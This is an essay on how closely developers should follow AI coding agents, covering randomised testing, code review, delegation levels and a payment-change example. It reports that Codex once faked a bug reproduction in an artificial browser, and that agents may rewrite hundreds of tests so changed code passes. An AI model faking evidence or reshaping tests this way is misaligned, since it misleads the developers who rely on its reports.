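In *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, Dan Luu (2026) is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed if the testing is good enough. Luu bases this on about ten years at Centaur, which designed processors. Centaur reviewed code only when someone wanted a second opinion on a difficult part, yet it shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year.

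The company relied on randomised testing, or fuzzing, in which a program generates many varied inputs and checks how the product responds. About 1,000 machines ran tests around the clock for about 20 designers and 20 test engineers. Most of the machines ran new tests instead of repeating old ones, and the engineers kept any test that found a bug they then fixed. Luu estimates that testing took 55% of the company's effort. Luu says that typical software companies rely on review and ship perhaps a thousand times as many bugs per person, so they have little reason to think review is keeping them safe.

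The comparison comes from one company before coding agents existed, and Centaur's designers presumably understood the designs they had produced themselves. Skipping review of a colleague's work is less risky than having nobody understand it. Luu also warns that models write poor tests unless a person directs them closely, and that agents will quickly degrade anything the tests don't protect. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had caused a bug. Codex produced a convincing video of the program working before the change and failing after it, but it had faked the failure in an artificial browser.

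Osmani thinks tests are necessary but not enough, because nobody can write a test for behaviour that never occurred to them. His example is an item that turns completely transparent when a user drags it. If an agent changes how a program behaves and updates hundreds of tests to match, the tests will pass whether or not the change was good. Detailed specifications don't solve this either, since two engineers can follow the same specification and produce programs that behave differently in ways users will notice.

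Randomised testing partly answers this objection. The shop could test the rule that it must never charge an order twice, using a simulated card company that sometimes reports a failure after taking the money. An experienced tester might routinely include that fault, so the test could catch the missing wait even if everyone had forgotten the reason for it. With Luu's method, developers can read much less code, but they still have to think of the rules the program must always follow.

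Willison (2026) quotes Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who thinks production code written by Claude should meet a higher standard than code written by people. Cherny says Anthropic's safeguards include daily fuzzing and automated reviews of code and security, and warns that a program can become hard to maintain without them.

### Steering more or producing less

Developers can also stay involved without spending all day reading. Junior developers coached by Edward Yang found that working with agents required them to read far more code than they were used to, and they asked how to get better at it. In *Read Less, Steer More*, Yang advises developers to tell the agent exactly how they want the code to look and to make it justify anything that doesn't make sense. For those who want to understand every line, Yang recommends treating the agent as "a really fast typist". Developers don't complain about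 reading code they have just written, and the more closely they direct the agent, the more familiar its code will be.

Yang thinks modern agents should generally be allowed to edit without approval, but wants beginners to spend some time reading every edit to learn how the models behave. Yang also thinks developers who are discovering something new about a problem should take their time. Yang gives no measurements, though the students in *(Im)Paired Programming* who restated the task in terms of the code understood their programs better than those who pasted the task in. Yang's advice suits developers who already have a design in mind, because someone who has never worked with payments, for example, won't know what to insist on.

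Mario Zechner, who created the agent framework Pi, worries more about the amount of code. In *Thoughts on slowing the fuck down* (2026), he argues that people who write code by hand can add only so many small faults in a day, and that they eventually fix those faults because they suffer from them. Agents can add faults much faster, and a developer who has stopped following the work doesn't notice them until a new feature won't fit or an update deletes somebody's data.

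By then, the agents may not be able to repair the program. An agent has to search for the code it needs, and Zechner says it misses more as the codebase grows. It then duplicates the code it missed, which makes the codebase even larger.

Zechner calls this evidence anecdotal, and models have improved since the essay appeared in March 2026. Large migrations suggest that agents can handle a lot of code, but a migration is unusually well defined because the old program shows how the new one should behave.

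Zechner also delegates plenty of work. A good task for an agent can be done without knowledge of the whole system, lets the agent check its own results, and produces nothing critical. For other work, Zechner advises limiting each day's generated code to what the developer can review. He also suggests that developers write the program's overall structure by hand or pair with the agent on it.

### Three ways to work with an agent

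A developer can vary how closely they follow a task:

- **Full delegation with tests:** The agent finishes the task, and the developer checks the result and the tests.
- **Delegation with check-ins:** The agent does most of the work alone but asks at decision points and reports before its first edit. The developer reads the parts that matter most.
- **Turn-by-turn pairing:** The developer discusses and accepts each edit before the next one, and writes some of the code.

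| | Full delegation with tests | Delegation with check-ins | Turn-by-turn pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long the code will be used | Hours or days | Months or years | Years, with other code built on it |
| Cost of an error | Running it again | Some rework or a few complaints | Lost money, lost data or injury |
| Novelty | A familiar problem with an answer that is easy to check | Familiar parts in a new combination | Nobody knows yet what a good design looks like |
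| Reversibility | Delete the file | Restore the old version and tidy up | Nobody can fully undo the effects |

These pairings are a judgement, since no experiment appears to have compared all three on the same tasks. The rows can also conflict. For example, code that sets the colours of an internal report may last for years, but nobody needs to understand it in advance. Cost and reversibility should usually count for more than lifetime.

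Novelty matters because agents are weaker when there is no established answer. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked agents to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement. A task can also be routine for the agent but new to the developer, who may choose to pair to learn.

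### A throwaway script

Suppose the shop has taken over customers from a competitor and wants to know how many of them share an email address with an existing account. The developer needs the number once, for a meeting. An agent can write a script that counts the matches in a copy of the customer list.

Full delegation makes sense here. Reading the script might take 15 minutes, while a few checks take five. The developer could add three duplicates to the copy, including one that differs from the original only in capitalization, and see whether the script finds them. They could also look up several of the reported matches by hand. If the count is wrong, the agent can fix the script and rerun it within minutes.

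A developer should work closely with the agent on a script that merges duplicate accounts in a shop's live database, even if the shop will run it once and then delete it. A wrong merge could show one customer another customer's orders. The developer should at least agree on the matching rule with the agent, try the script on a copy, and confirm that a working backup exists. Closer collaboration also makes sense for a one-off counting script if a colleague sets it to run every night, because other people will then start relying on its results.

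### A change to payment code

Now suppose the shop wants its checkout to finish within one second, which means changing how it retries failed payments. The code will last for years, an error costs customers money, and a refund doesn't fully undo the harm if a double charge has already emptied someone's account.

The developer doesn't have to follow every part of the change equally closely:

1. The agent investigates without editing and lists everything that uses the retry code. The developer finds out why the wait is there, from a colleague or the card company if necessary.
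2. The developer writes down what must always be true. The shop must never charge an order twice, and it must never ship an order that nobody has paid for.
3. The developer and the agent work turn by turn on the few lines that decide when to retry. The developer writes them or accepts them one edit at a time.
4. The agent does the rest alone, including the "payment pending" page and the email to the customer. The developer tries these out and skims the code.
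5. The agent writes randomised tests for the two rules, and the developer checks that the simulated card company sometimes reports a failure after taking the money.
6. The shop turns on the change for 1% of customers and looks for double charges before extending it to everyone.

Suppose, for illustration, that collaborating closely on a payment change takes two extra hours, and that a mistake would double-charge 200 customers, each of whom would need 15 minutes of help. Helping them would take 50 hours, so the extra two hours are worthwhile if they make the mistake at least four percentage points less likely. This calculation omits the customers who never come back and the time the developer will save on the next payment change.

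### What one person needs to know and what the team needs to know

Nobody on the team has to understand the whole shop, but the person who approves a change needs to know what it does for customers, what else it could affect, how to turn it off, and whom to ask about anything they don't understand.

The team as a whole needs to know much more. For every part that could do serious damage, someone must be able to explain why it works as it does and repair it if the agent is wrong or unavailable. A second person should be able to do the same in case the first is away.

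Code review used to spread some of this knowledge because, as Osmani points out, reviewers had to understand a colleague's change and learned about the system as they did. If two developers now delegate their work and approve each other's changes after a quick look, possibly neither can explain the changes that carry both their names. Osmani adds that managers can't see this in their usual figures, because the team still delivers changes quickly and the tests still pass.

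A team can find such gaps by occasionally picking a part of the program and asking who could explain it without an agent. If nobody can explain the payment code, the next change to it is a good one to make turn by turn, preferably with two people at the screen. In a team of five, perhaps two need to know exactly how the card company's false reports lead to double charges. The other three need to know that the wait is there for a reason, and which two colleagues to ask before changing it.
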